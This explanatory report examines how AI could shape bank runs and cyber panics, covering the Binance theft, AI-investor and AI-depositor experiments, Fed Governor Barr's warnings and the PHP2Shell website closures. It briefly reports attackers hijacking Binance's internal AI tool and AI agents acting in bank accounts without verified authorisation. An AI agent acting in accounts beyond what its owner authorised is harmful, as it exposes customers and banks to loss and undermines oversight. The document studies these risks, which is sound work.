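In a second version of the model, banks react to the missing money. Each bank stops sending payments for the rest of the day once its outflows exceed its inflows by more than they did at any moment in 2018. This protects its own reserves but leaves other banks short, and some of them stop paying too. By evening, the shortfalls have spread to banks that had little to do with the first one.

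Hoarding of this kind raises the share of impaired banks by only about 1%, but it has a much larger effect on payments. Even excluding the attacked bank, banks fail to make payments worth about three-quarters of one day's US GDP. Most of these payments are between financial firms rather than for wages or suppliers' bills, so the comparison with GDP probably overstates the immediate harm to ordinary businesses.

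After the attacks of 11 September 2001 damaged communications in Manhattan, some banks could not send payments, and others held on to cash because they didn't know what they would receive. Duffie and Younger note that this hoarding can become self-fulfilling, since a bank that expects late payments has a reason to pay late too.

The banks in the model react only to money that fails to arrive. Eisenbach and colleagues acknowledge that if news of the attack became public, banks that had received every payment might hoard cash too, and the disruption would be larger. A longer outage would also be worse, with the average cash shortage across the system growing from $122 billion on the first day to about $1 trillion by the fifth.

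Duffie and Younger suggest setting up an emergency bank that would stay dormant until a crisis, then keep payments moving between large financial firms. It would hold only deposits at the Fed. They recognise that such a safe bank could itself speed up a run, because frightened depositors would want to move their money there. They therefore suggest that it pay no interest and limit opening balances.

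### Withdrawals after real attacks

Real attacks have so far had much milder effects than these models allow for. In *Cyber Risk* (IMF, 2024), the International Monetary Fund (IMF) puts firms' reported direct losses from cyber incidents since 2020 at almost $28 billion. In a summary republished by EACCNY, a business association, the IMF said that no significant cyber run had yet occurred, though it found "modest and somewhat persistent deposit outflows" at smaller American banks after attacks.

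That pattern looks more like customers gradually changing banks than like a run. The evidence is useful because it is based on what depositors did, but it mostly covers attacks on single banks. A rare attack on many banks at once would barely affect the averages.

All three studies date from before AI-driven attacks became common. The IMF returned to the subject in *Financial stability risks mount as artificial intelligence fuels cyberattacks* (2026), arguing that AI makes it faster and cheaper to find weaknesses in software that many institutions share, so several could fail together. The article gives no new estimate of withdrawals. Eisenbach and colleagues had earlier modelled a similar shared failure without AI, in which an attack on a technology supplier stopped several banks from sending payments and banks with an average of 60% of the system's assets became impaired.

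### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, where customers trade and store digital currencies. The FBI blamed a North Korean group. Binance had held $171 billion in assets the day before, according to The Straits Times' *Binance details US$3.6 billion in net outflows after cyber theft* (2026), so the thieves took a little under 4% of its assets.

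A loss that small can still cause a run. Unless Binance replaced the missing money, the last customers to withdraw would have found nothing left, so everyone would have had a reason to hurry.

Binance froze withdrawals for about two days and promised to cover the loss itself. By the time it published its first withdrawal figures, it had replaced about 95% of the stolen currency from its treasury and from emergency and insurance funds. It began to reopen on Sunday 1 November, starting with 15 digital currencies, and posted frequent updates. Its co-chief executive Richard Teng later said it had replaced 98% of the stolen currency, according to Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews, AI Tool* (2026).

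Customers withdrew money, but not on the scale of a run. CBS News' *Binance customers withdraw more than $4.6 billion after crypto heist* (2026) reported that Binance first counted more than $4.6 billion in withdrawals and just over $1 billion in deposits. That left a net outflow of $3.64 billion, or 2.1% of its assets. By Monday the net outflow had reached $4.72 billion, or 2.8%, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Binance says customers pulled net US$4.7 billion after hack* (2026). Binance said withdrawals were levelling off after an initial spike. It had a net outflow of about $6 billion over 72 hours in 2022, after a rival exchange, FTX, collapsed.

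These figures cover only the first days and come from Binance, which had an incentive to appear stable. They may also overstate what customers took, because its other co-chief executive, Yi He, said that some of the transfers were between Binance's own accounts. Outside data reported in AsiaOne's *Binance clients pull $6b after hack as crypto world studies fallout* (2026) provide a rough check. Three rival exchanges together received about $400 million in 24 hours, which does not suggest a mass move to competitors, but customers could have moved their currency into private storage.

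On the Friday, while the freeze was still in place, alarmed investors withdrew $643 million from funds that hold bitcoin, the largest digital currency, and its price fell to a six-week low. The price recovered over the weekend.

Binance's response resembled the remedies for a bank run. The freeze stopped customers from racing to withdraw, and by the time withdrawals resumed, the company had replaced nearly all the missing money. No government insured the accounts, so customers depended on Binance's own funds. This worked because the loss was small compared with the company's resources, and Binance knew how much was missing. A bank with corrupted records might not know how much it owed each customer, so it might be unable to promise repayment.

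Some customers also had reasons to stay that were unrelated to trust. Binance held about six times the assets of the next-largest exchange, and an investment manager quoted in The Straits Times said that anyone who wanted to trade digital currencies had to be on it. Others had less to withdraw, including one user who told reporters that he had kept little money on exchanges since FTX failed. A trading firm that kept about a quarter of its trading capital at Binance responded with a sensible precaution rather than panic, planning to cut that by roughly a third.

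The theft is a weaker test of fear of AI than it first appears. When withdrawals reopened, press reports said the apparent cause was an employee's compromised laptop. Binance did not disclose until two days later, on 3 November, that the hackers had hijacked one of its internal AI tools (Cabral 2026, *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used*). Customers who stayed on the Sunday and Monday were therefore reacting to an enormous theft, not to news that an AI system had failed. The published withdrawal figures end at about the time of the disclosure, so they can't show whether it made more people leave.

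### Does it matter to depositors that AI was involved?

One view is that AI will make cyberattacks more frequent but will not change how depositors respond to each one. A customer who can't reach an account has the same problem whether a person or a program found the weakness. AI was also only one of the risks at Binance. A security expert quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* pointed to fake job interviews as well as the company's AI tools. If this view is right, the IMF's findings remain a fair guide to the typical attack. Customers may even become calmer with experience. Hackers had already robbed several other digital-currency firms in 2026 when Binance was hacked, and most Binance customers didn't rush to leave.

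The other view is that depositors learn more about banks that have not been attacked from news of an AI-driven attack. Suppose a company keeps its payroll money at Bank B and learns of an attack on Bank A. The chance that Bank B is also compromised might be 1% if the attackers used a weakness specific to Bank A, but 50% if they used a flaw in software that many banks share.

A company that thinks there is a 5% chance of a shared flaw would put the risk to its own money at about 3.5%. If a report that AI found the flaw raises its estimate of that chance to 30%, the risk rises to almost 16%. Suppose being locked out would be 20 times as bad for the company as moving the money. It should then move the money if the risk exceeds 5%, so it stays in the first case and leaves in the second. The number of attacks is the same in both cases, but the report changes what the company infers from one of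 them.

These numbers are invented, and the size of the real shift is unknown. The IMF's argument about shared software makes the direction of the shift plausible. But the IMF also noted that specialised, closed financial software is harder to attack than widely used open software, though it expected that protection to erode quickly. Depositors would need to know which kind the attackers had exploited, and even the bank may not know in the first days.

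The first view fits the evidence better when attackers rob a single firm that can cover its losses, as at Binance. The second is stronger when the weakness might be shared, but there are no published withdrawal figures to test it against yet. A depositor who believes every bank has the same flaw gains nothing by switching banks, and so is more likely to move the money into banknotes or funds that hold government debt. Duffie and Younger thought such funds were large enough to absorb the big banks' wholesale deposits, but might not be able to do so quickly enough. They also doubted the funds could handle daily wage and bill payments, so companies could have trouble spending the money they had moved to safety.

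## AI agents as depositors and investors

In the bank runs described so far, people decided when to withdraw. An AI agent, a system that takes actions such as moving money on a user's behalf, could decide without asking anyone. If agents withdrew at the first bad news, they might cause a run on a bank where human customers would have kept their money. People who expected this would have a new reason to withdraw first, even if they trusted the bank.

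### A fund with artificial investors

Anand and colleagues tested how AI investors behave when others might run. They gave the AIs shares in an imaginary mutual fund to manage and compared their choices with what theory predicts for rational people.

The fund has 50 investors with one share each, and 20 of them never sell. The other 30 decide separately whether to redeem, which means handing back the share for 1 now, or to wait. The fund must sell 1.25 of its assets to pay out 1, because hurried sales fetch less. What remains earns a return that depends on the fundamentals, measured by a strength s between 0 and 1. If W investors redeem, each of the others gets

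payment for waiting = 2s × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W)

At a strength of 0.6, this gives:

| Other investors who redeem | Payment for redeeming | Payment for waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.20 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.13 |
| 20 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 29 | 1 | 0.79 |

Waiting therefore pays better as long as fewer than 20 others redeem. Redeeming is better at strengths below 0.5 even if everyone else waits, and waiting is better above about 0.76 even if all 29 others redeem. As in the simple bank model, everyone waiting and everyone redeeming are both stable outcomes between those values if everyone knows the strength exactly, but small errors in private estimates produce a single threshold, about 0.57, below which a run occurs.

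At strengths above 0.5, the investors would earn more as a group if they all waited, so any redemption is wasteful. Anand and colleagues define the fund's fragility as the average share of the 30 investors who redeem at strengths above 0.5. With evenly spread strengths, fragility would be about 14% if all the investors redeemed below 0.57 and none did above it, and 70% if that cutoff were 0.85.

### Why the trial-and-error learners ran

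The first kind of artificial investor uses Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. It starts with no information about the fund. For each level of the fund's strength, it keeps one score for redeeming and one for waiting, and it usually picks the option with the higher score. It then moves the chosen option's score a tenth of the way towards the payment it received. Early in training it often explores by choosing at random, but it does this less and less over 500,000 rounds.

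Thirty of these learners did well as long as the fund always paid the amount set by the formula. They all redeemed when strength was below about 0.56, which is close to the theoretical threshold, and all waited when it was above. Each behaved as if every other investor were equally likely to redeem or wait.

Anand and colleagues then added the risk of default. The fund now paid investors who waited a larger sum with probability s and nothing otherwise, which left their average payment unchanged. An investor who cares only about the average should behave as before, but the learners now redeemed at strengths up to about 0.85.

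Suppose the strength is 0.8 and everyone is waiting. The fund pays 2 with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise, so waiting earns 1.6 on average, compared with 1 for redeeming. Suppose also that a learner's score for waiting has reached 1.6. Five defaults in a row cut it to 1.44, 1.30, 1.17, 1.05 and then 0.94, which is below the score for redeeming. The chance that any given five rounds all end in default is 1 in 3,125, but training is long enough for such streaks to occur.

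The learner now redeems and gets 1 every time. It never finds out what waiting would have paid, so the score for waiting stays too low. A score that is too high corrects itself, because the learner keeps waiting and sees the defaults. Random exploration can correct a low score early in training, but by the end it has almost stopped. Each learner that stops waiting also forces the fund to sell assets, which reduces the payment to the rest. Still, waiting at this strength would earn 1.05 on average even if all the others redeemed, so redeeming is a mistake whatever the others do.

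Researchers call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one. The effect weakened when defaults caused smaller losses. In a version where a failed fund still paid 0.75 and the average return was unchanged, the strength at which the learners stopped redeeming fell by about 0.2. Slower learning delayed the effect but did not prevent it.

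The effect depends on the learner seeing only its own payments. A real investor who sells a fund can look up how it did afterwards, and a trading firm could feed those returns to its algorithm. The experiment is therefore a warning about badly designed training more than a forecast of how trading programs will behave. It does show that software can learn to run from a sound fund without any rumour, and that many copies can learn the same mistake.

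### Why the language models disagreed

The second kind of investor was a large language model, DeepSeek's R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. Each of the 30 investors was a separate copy given the same rules, numbers and instruction to maximise its return. The models were not trained on the game.

The AI agents all redeemed when the fund was very weak and all waited when it was very strong. At strengths in between, some redeemed and others waited. The risk of default made almost no difference to their choices, because they calculated average payments instead of learning from bad luck.

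Anand and colleagues found from the written reasoning that the models did the arithmetic well but differed in what they expected one another to do. At a strength of 0.55, redeeming becomes the better choice once 13.3 other investors redeem, and the models' average estimate was 13.6. Some models expected the others to settle on the outcome that was best for everyone, while some expected them to play safe. Others assumed that redeeming and waiting were equally likely, or guarded against the worst case. The rules of the game do not determine which of these expectations is right.

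A split like this can leave the investors who wait worse off. If 15 investors redeem at a strength of 0.55, those who wait get 0.98 each instead of the 1.10 everyone could have had. An outsider also can't predict how many will redeem.

The disagreement disappeared when each model received its own slightly inaccurate estimate of the fund's strength. All 30 reasoned that the others would redeem if their estimates fell below a cut-off, and they redeemed at close to the rate theory predicts. Less accurate information made the models more predictable because it gave them a common way to think about one another. In a real scare, however, most agents would probably read the same headlines, which is closer to the version in which the models disagreed.

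The results also depended on the wording of the instructions. Fewer agents redeemed when Anand and colleagues removed every mention of money and funds. They suspect that training on human feedback has made such models cautious about financial losses. An agent told to keep its owner's savings safe, rather than to maximise returns, might redeem much sooner. The experiment also tested only one model, which newer models have since surpassed.

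Fragility among the language models stayed close to the theoretical benchmark and rose, as theory predicts, when the fund's assets were harder to sell. It was much higher among the trial-and-error learners facing default risk. A later summary, *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), suggests that financial firms may need to know which AI tools their customers use, and that circuit breakers may be needed to slow mass redemptions.

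### What people do if they expect agents to run

The experiment did not mix people and software in the same fund, but its formula can show how people should respond to agents they expect to redeem. Suppose ten of the 30 active investors are agents, and the other 20 are people who are certain the agents will redeem. The people's run threshold then rises from 0.57 to 0.61. With 20 such agents, it rises to 0.66. A fund with a strength of 0.59 would keep all its investors if none were agents, but if ten were agents, every human investor would leave too.

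The threshold depends only on what people expect the agents to do, so a false story that AI agents are about to empty a bank would raise it as much as a true one, if people believed both equally. A run could then happen even if all the agents would have left their deposits in the bank.

The effect is limited. In this example, a third of the active investors must be agents to move the threshold by 0.04, and a fund or bank well above the threshold would be unaffected. Fear of agents would mainly endanger institutions already close to a run.

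### Language models in place of human depositors

In *Social Contagion and Bank Runs*, Rajan and Ruaño (2026) used language models as stand-ins for people. They simulated three banks with 50 depositors each. They modelled one on Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in a run in March 2023, another on First Republic, and the third on a healthier regional bank.

In each round, a language model (GPT-4.1 mini) read a description of one depositor, the bank's finances, the share of depositors who withdrew in the previous round, and posts from that depositor's contacts. It then chose whether to withdraw or stay, and could write a post. The banks paid withdrawals from cash first, then sold assets at a discount of 10–15%. Rajan and Ruaño used tweets from March 2023 to decide how closely to connect the depositors.

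They ran 245 combinations of settings 20 times each with different random draws, for a total of 4,900 runs. They varied how many depositors the banks shared, how densely the depositors were connected, and the spillover rate, which controls how strongly bad news about Silicon Valley Bank affects depositors elsewhere. The script largely determined Silicon Valley Bank's decline, so the main question was whether First Republic would follow.

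Rajan and Ruaño report a sharp jump in contagion at a spillover rate of about 0.10. Below it First Republic usually survived, and above it First Republic usually failed. They also switched off the channels of contagion separately:

| Channels switched on | Runs in which First Republic failed |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Spillover only | 5% |
| Social network only | 5% |
| Shared depositors only | 20% |
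| Shared depositors and social network | 65% |
| All three | 85% |

These figures make the jump less convincing. With shared depositors and the social network at their usual settings, First Republic failed in 65% of simulations even with no spillover, so 0.10 cannot be the tipping point there. Each percentage also comes from only 20 simulations. The table better supports another of their findings, that channels which do little harm separately can do a lot of harm together.

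The simulation also provides little evidence about AI itself. When Rajan and Ruaño replaced the language model with a simple formula that combined the bank's condition, social posts and recent withdrawals, the jump appeared in about the same place. They take this as reassurance that the result does not depend on quirks of the language model, but it also means that the result comes mostly from how they built the banks and the network.

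### How much the simulation shows about real people

Rajan and Ruaño compared their artificial depositors with people in one laboratory experiment. The people chose between a fragile bank that paid more and a safer bank that paid less, and then decided whether to withdraw early. The language model's choices changed in the same direction as people's. As the fragile bank became more vulnerable, the model chose the safer bank more often, and it withdrew early mainly when the vulnerability was high. Its choices varied less than people's, and showing it examples made them match people's choices less closely.

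This check covers only the first round, before anyone could react to other people's withdrawals. It doesn't test how depositors respond to worried posts and to others leaving, which is the behaviour that matters most in the simulation. The model was also instructed that a depositor is more likely to withdraw if many contacts are worried or if many people withdrew in the last round, so some of the contagion was written into the instructions.

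Their comparison with existing theory also has a problem. They put Silicon Valley Bank's strength at 0.93 and the run threshold at 0.25, which should mean that almost nobody withdraws. Yet they report that the theory predicts withdrawals by more than 99% of depositors, and they count this prediction as a failure of the theory.

The largest difference from real life may be that every depositor in the simulation is asked several times a day whether to withdraw, a question most people never ask themselves. In the main run with language models, the withdrawal rate was 81.3% among depositors without full insurance and 34.5% among insured ones. A lower rate among insured depositors is plausible, but 34.5% looks far too high. In the Swedbank scare of 2011, customers withdrew about 1.5% of deposits.

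Another study, *Bank Run, Interrupted*, gives artificial depositors ages, incomes and other personal traits, then shows them a viral panic post. It compares their answers with human benchmarks before it tests different messages from the bank. This is a useful way to discard bad messages cheaply. But matching what people say they would do is not enough to predict what they will do, as the surveys before Y2K showed.

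Simulations of this kind can't yet show how likely a run is, but they can identify combinations of conditions that deserve attention, such as two banks that share many customers. A simulated depositor that reconsiders every few hours, reads every post and acts at once is not much like a person, but may be quite like an AI agent watching an account.

### Runs that take minutes

Danielsson and Uthemann argue that AI will make financial crises faster and more abrupt. AI systems process information better than people, often rely on the same data, and act more quickly. All three make it more likely that many investors will reach the same conclusion at nearly the same moment. Speed can also help, since systems that classify a shock as harmless can start buying sooner.

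In the mutual fund example, better information could make a crisis more abrupt. If investors' private estimates of the fund's strength are off by up to 0.05, redemptions grow gradually from none to all as that strength falls from 0.62 to 0.52. If AI reduces the error to 0.01, the whole change happens between 0.58 and 0.56. Managers of a weakening fund would then see almost no withdrawals until just before all investors redeemed, so they would lose the early warning that a gradual rise in withdrawals provides.

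The experiment supports only part of the argument about shared data. The trial-and-error learners moved together, but identical language models with identical information did so only when the fund was clearly weak or clearly strong.

The IMF's *Containing Technology-Driven Bank Runs* (2024) described tools that could move deposits between banks instantly under rules set by the customer, for example to earn more interest or avoid banks that looked unsafe. It suggested that such tools might open accounts by themselves once a customer had uploaded the documents. It called the future effect of AI uncertain, but said that runs might become significantly more frequent.

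Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, gave a similar warning in Milan on 16 November 2026, in *Speech by Governor Barr on some potential financial stability implications* (Barr, 2026). According to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026), he said that agents might notice a better interest rate or signs of trouble at a bank and move deposits automatically, leaving banks and regulators less time to respond. The Hong Kong newspaper 信報's *AI丨聯儲局官員警告 智能體自動轉帳或加速銀行擠提* (2026) reported that he thought this could shorten a run to minutes.

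Barr also worried that traders who use a few similar AI models might all react to news in the same way, though he said that few firms yet let generative AI trade by itself. According to Coglianese (2026), in *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*, he stressed that even agents acting properly for their owners could speed up a run. Three days earlier, the Fed had reported that 87% of the people it consulted about financial stability named AI as an important risk. Their worries included cyberattacks, complicated borrowing by AI companies and a fall in share prices, so the figure doesn't measure fear of runs.

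Most remedies for a run would come too late if depositors' money left within ten minutes. A standing promise such as deposit insurance avoids this problem because it is in place before the run begins. But it works only if AI agents take the insurance into account, and some may not.

### Leaving for a better rate

Agents might also move money for reasons other than fear. In September 2026 the chief economist of Apollo, an American investment firm, warned that AI agents could take cheap deposits away from banks by moving households' cash into accounts paying 3–5%, when the national average rate was 0.1%. *“AI代理时代”的银行危机*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reported that he called the result a bank run.

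Moving deposits to earn more interest would differ from the runs in this history because a household would have good reason to move whether or not others did, and would not need to be first. On $10,000, it would earn about $300 to $500 a year instead of $10. The bank could keep the money by paying more interest, though this would cut its profits and might weaken it.

Such an outflow might be mistaken for a run. At Toyokawa in 1973, a shopkeeper's wife took an ordinary payment for proof that the bank was failing. If a bank loses 5% of its deposits in an afternoon because many agents found the same attractive rate elsewhere, it might have trouble persuading its other customers that nothing is wrong. Agents programmed to watch for sudden outflows might also react.

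### Unidentified agents in bank accounts

Barr said that large banks had found AI agents trying to act in retail accounts when the banks could not verify that the agents were authorised or confirm that they were following the customer's instructions. Pape (2026), in *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*, reported that two industry leaders had already warned at a conference in June that banks had not designed their identity and fraud checks for software acting as the customer.

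A customer may have given an agent permission even if the bank can't verify it. Someone might give an agent a password and ask it to pay the electricity bill. The bank would see a correct login and an unusual pattern of clicks, much as it would if a thief had stolen the password. Barr's remark establishes that agents had tried to act in accounts, but not that they took money or lacked their owners' permission.

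Some of the coverage dropped this distinction. 信報 wrote that the agents had attempted unauthorised operations. The American site Townhall turned a problem with checking identities into a claim that AI could enter anyone's account, under the headline *Fed Governor Warns That AI Can Access Your Bank Account Without Permission* (Charles, 2026). Its description of the story also mentioned rapid bank runs.

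The second version is much more frightening for a depositor. A bank could not calm that fear by showing healthy accounts, and because the claim applies to every bank, an alarmed customer would be more likely to withdraw cash than to switch banks. An accurate warning could therefore feed a fear that its author did not express, although a headline is not evidence that anyone withdrew money.

Barr proposed safeguards that would address both versions. Banks would verify that the customer had agreed to each action, technical controls would limit what an agent could do, and agents would operate under fixed rules and broader values. Checking each action would also slow a run, because an agent would have to wait for its owner's approval before moving money. But the wait would remove some of the convenience that people use agents for, and in a panic many owners might just approve.

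### Technical hurdles and habit

Six weeks before Barr's speech, Crosman (2026) took a calmer view in American Banker. *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* reported that technical hurdles and depositors' inertia made it unlikely that Meta's Muse, or any other agent, would soon sweep consumers' deposits out of their banks.

The interest rates quoted by Apollo's economist are good evidence of inertia among savers. People can already earn 30 to 50 times as much on their savings with a few minutes' work, and many haven't done it. Some of them probably wouldn't set up an agent either. Agents also face technical obstacles. An identity check that can't tell an agent from a thief may block both, and a bank can limit how much any customer transfers in a day.

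But inertia protects banks only from customers who have to make the effort each time, and someone who sets up an agent may never have to decide again. PYMNTS's *The Next Bank Run May Start With an AI Hack* points out that a worried person may pause or call the bank, while software programmed to respond to risk alerts may carry out its instructions immediately. Technical obstacles may also shrink as banks compete to let customers use agents.

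The risk from AI agents depends on whose money they control. If agents managing 5% of a bank's deposits all withdrew the money together, the bank would lose it in minutes. Most banks could pay that from cash, and the withdrawals would be dangerous mainly if they frightened other customers. Household savings are mostly insured, so an agent that took the insurance into account would have little reason to withdraw them.

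A small number of large depositors drove the American bank runs of March 2023, according to research that Rajan and Ruaño cite, and much of their money was uninsured. A few dozen corporate finance departments whose software follows similar rules could therefore move more money than a million households with AI agents. These departments also have staff who can test the software, and good reason to set it to withdraw money early.

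## The PHP flaws of October 2026 and websites taken offline as a precaution

On 21 October 2026, public bodies and other organisations in several countries closed or restricted websites that were working normally. They feared that attackers would exploit two newly announced software flaws before engineers could repair them. Each owner was trying to close its site before an attacker arrived, whereas depositors in a run race one another.

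### Two flaws and a leak

The flaws, known together as PHP2Shell, were in PHP, a programming language that about 70% of websites use. They let an attacker run programs on somebody else's server without logging in. Each scored 9.2 out of 10 for severity.

AI helped to show how dangerous the flaws were, but a developer had found the first sign of trouble in 2024 while fixing a different bug, according to *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) by the PHP Foundation, a non-profit that pays for work on the language. PHP's developers suspected that attackers might be able to exploit the problem but could not find a way. Every possible fix had drawbacks, the security team made decisions by consensus, and the work stalled repeatedly. The Foundation calls the delay a structural failure.

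On 30 July 2026 the security firm Calif began an audit of PHP under an OpenAI programme called Patch the Planet. On 11 August Calif reported a working attack, and OpenAI independently reported the attack's underlying cause the same day. According to Constantin's *PHP2Shell* (2026), OpenAI said advanced AI had found the problem before attackers did.

Developers spent the next ten weeks preparing fixes. They shared them privately with the biggest web hosts so that much of the internet would be safe before anyone announced the flaws, according to Whittaker's *PHP had a rough week for security* (2026). The public release was due on 22 October, but the flaws' official reference numbers began to circulate online at about 15:00 UTC on 20 October. PHP warned the public of two critical flaws that same day, according to eSecurity Planet's *PHP Warns of Two Critical Flaws as Emergency Patches Near*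 (2026).

The developers then brought the release forward and published the fixes on 21 October, at 13:40 UTC according to EconoTimes' *PHP’s Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026). For almost 23 hours, attackers knew that serious flaws existed and most site owners could not yet repair them. *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026), by the security firm OffSeq, reports that the firm's decoy servers, which record attacks, received their first suspicious request about seven hours after the leak.

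### Which sites went dark

Security agencies in Europe, Australia, Japan and Britain told PHP users to update immediately or take their sites offline until they could, according to The News International's *Government websites go dark after being hit by programming language vulnerability* (2026). The US National Security Agency gave similar advice.

Many public bodies took websites offline as a precaution. These included Australia's national cybersecurity website, some New South Wales government sites, and government, school and hospital sites in parts of Europe (Raw Story, *Mass 'Black October' panic as insiders suddenly whisper about possible internet lockdowns*, 2026). The British government ordered dozens of official sites offline, and Baroness Lloyd told the House of Lords that this was to protect data (McElroy, *UK orders dozens of official websites offline after flaw warnings*, 2026).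 Municipalities and the BBC also took precautions.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which operates Wikipedia, took only supporting services offline until it could update them safely, and it warned that its wikis might also have outages, according to EconoTimes' *PHP Patches Two Critical Flaws Found Through AI-Assisted Research* (2026).

News of the British order appeared almost a day after the fixes came out. A site might stay closed that long because installing a fix on an old server can be slow. The flaws affected versions of PHP going back more than a decade, but the October releases fixed only the four newest series. OffSeq lists separate fixes for three older series and none for versions before those.

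Nobody seems to have published a total for the hours these sites spent offline, or for the harm to their users. Malwarebytes' *PHP2Shell* (2026) described the closures as temporary, and much of the harm was probably delay. A resident can wait two days to pay a parking fine, but a patient may need a hospital's phone number at once. The Dutch national cybersecurity centre also took its own site offline, so the closures included two sites, one in the Netherlands and one in Australia, where other website owners might have looked for advice.

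### The choice facing one owner

Suppose a town council would lose £20,000 from a day offline and £1 million from a break-in, counting stolen records and the work of rebuilding its systems. It should take its website offline for the day if the chance of a break-in before it can install the fix is above 2%.

Fear of AI raises the council's estimate. Owners used to have some time to install a fix while attackers worked out how to exploit the flaw. *Governments across Europe take sites offline over PHP security flaws* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a researcher who thought this time might have disappeared: "With AI, exploitation may happen instantly, on a large scale." An owner who believed this might well have raised their estimate from 0.5% to 3%, even though the flaw, the server and the records were the same.

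Owners who agree about the danger can still be right to make different choices. The figures below are invented.

| Site | Cost of a day offline | Cost of a break-in | Close if the chance exceeds | Decision at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National tax office | £500,000 | £50 million | 1% | Close |
| Town council | £20,000 | £1 million | 2% | Close |
| Village sports club | £50 | £1,000 | 5% | Stay open |
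| Online shop | £100,000 | £1 million | 10% | Stay open |

Sites that hold sensitive records and whose users can wait a day should be the first to close. Most of the closures reported in the news were at public bodies and non-profits, which fits this pattern, although a shop's website closing for a day is also less newsworthy than a government's.

A partial closure like Wikimedia's may be better than staying fully open or closing completely. If restricting access costs the council £5,000 and reduces the chance of a break-in from 3% to 1%, the average total cost is £15,000, compared with £20,000 for closing completely.

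Unlike a bank run, these shutdowns have no tipping point, because a council that keeps its website up is in no more danger when its neighbour's site goes down, unless it depends on the neighbour's systems. Website owners may still copy one another. A council that sees others shutting down may conclude that they know something, and an official who alone keeps a site up will be blamed for a break-in. But owners can shut down on the same morning without copying one another, because they use the same software and received the same warning at the same time.

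Closing can also make sense for each council but do more harm than good overall. If 1,000 such councils stay open at a 3% risk, about 30 will suffer break-ins, at a total cost of £30 million. If all of them close, they lose £20 million, so closing is worthwhile for the councils even though about 970 of them would not have been broken into. But suppose the users of each site also lose £15,000, which the council does not count. The closures then cost £35 million in total, £5 million more than the break-ins, and count as a panic in the sense used here.

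### How separate closures looked like a collapse

A site fails to load whether its owner has closed it or an attacker has wrecked it. Someone who tried council, school and government pages on the same morning could easily have concluded that the attack had already happened. LADbible's headline, *Websites plunge into darkness following AI warning amid global internet chaos* (2026), gave readers that impression. TechRadar's *PHP security crisis* listed the major websites "affected so far", a phrase that covers both sites that were attacked and sites that their owners closed as a precaution.

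By Thursday 22 October, "Black October" was trending on the social network X. People used the phrase for PHP2Shell and other scares of that week, including a report that banks had found AI agents in customers' accounts. Nick Dobos, an AI developer, posted that a bank run was imminent. His post is weak evidence that depositors were frightened, but it shows how quickly a fear about web servers could turn into a prediction about banks.

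News sites and commentators soon picked up the language. On Friday, Pereira (2026) used *Black October* as the headline for a report on governments taking sites offline. The same day, an Indian newspaper took its headline, *'Internet Is Going Into Lockdown'* (Kanchwala, 2026), from a claim by the cryptocurrency channel Coin Bureau, but the article reported only that organisations in several countries had taken some sites offline as a precaution. On Saturday, the technology analyst Hinchcliffe (2026), in *Black October Broke the Internet's Social Contract*, used the phrase as the name of a historical turning point, after which the open internet might give way to networks that people need permission to use.

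Central banks responded more quietly. On the Thursday, *Central banks monitoring global cyber security threat* (Morina, 2026) reported that they were watching the situation. The article covered the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and the Dutch and Finnish central banks, among others. Saying that they were monitoring a threat promised depositors nothing. The response was probably proportionate, though, because a closed council website does not affect anybody's bank balance, and an announcement about emergency cash might have suggested that the authorities expected a run.

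Talk of an internet shutdown did not end with the repairs. In early November a rumour spread that on the 17th hackers would wipe bank accounts and switch off the internet for three months. KRAKOBIT's *Hackers will wipe the banks and switch off the internet* (2026) traced it to one post on X by a Brazilian user, who had written that his source was unverified. The only official event planned for that day was a one-minute test of the American emergency broadcasting system. The rumour spread so far that by 5 November Kazakhstan's emergency ministry had to deny issuing such a warning. The October closures may have made the rumour easier to believe, since people had recently seen government sites go offline, but rumours of this kind also spread without such events.

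### What the attackers did

Attackers were interested in the flaws before the public knew of them. Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026) dates the earliest recorded attempt to 17 October, four days before the fixes. Amazon recorded the attempt but could not tell whether it would have worked against a real system (EconoTimes, *PHP Patched Two Critical Flaws Amid AI Research and Exploit Attempts*, 2026). Whittaker thinks some skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves.

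Arghire reported that mass activity began shortly after the release, but this doesn't show that attacks succeeded. OffSeq recorded attempts from only nine internet addresses in the first 48 hours, and nobody could have broken into its decoys. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported that attackers had exploited the flaws, but that there was still no sign of mass attacks. On 26 October the US cybersecurity agency CISA added both flaws to its list of flaws that attackers are known to have used, according to EconoTimes' *PHP Flaws Prompt Precautionary Shutdowns Without a Global Internet Outage* (2026).

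In the most serious attack reported in October, a group with suspected links to China used AI to help it take complete control of 25 servers and get into a network affiliated with the US government, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026). Some headlines went further than this evidence. A 4 November headline above an article by Ferreira (2026), *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, described the attack as ravaging servers.

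### Self-fulfilling failure or successful defence?

Six weeks later Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was still asking whether PHP2Shell had been a real emergency or mass hysteria. The best argument for hysteria is that owners caused most of the disruption the public noticed by taking their own websites offline, out of fear that websites would go down. Many other owners neither took their sites offline nor installed the fix, and most of them seem to have come to no harm. On 30 October Whittaker wrote that a lot of the internet was still vulnerable, but the mass break-ins that he and others had expected had not come. He thought the flaws had been too hard for most attackers to exploit.

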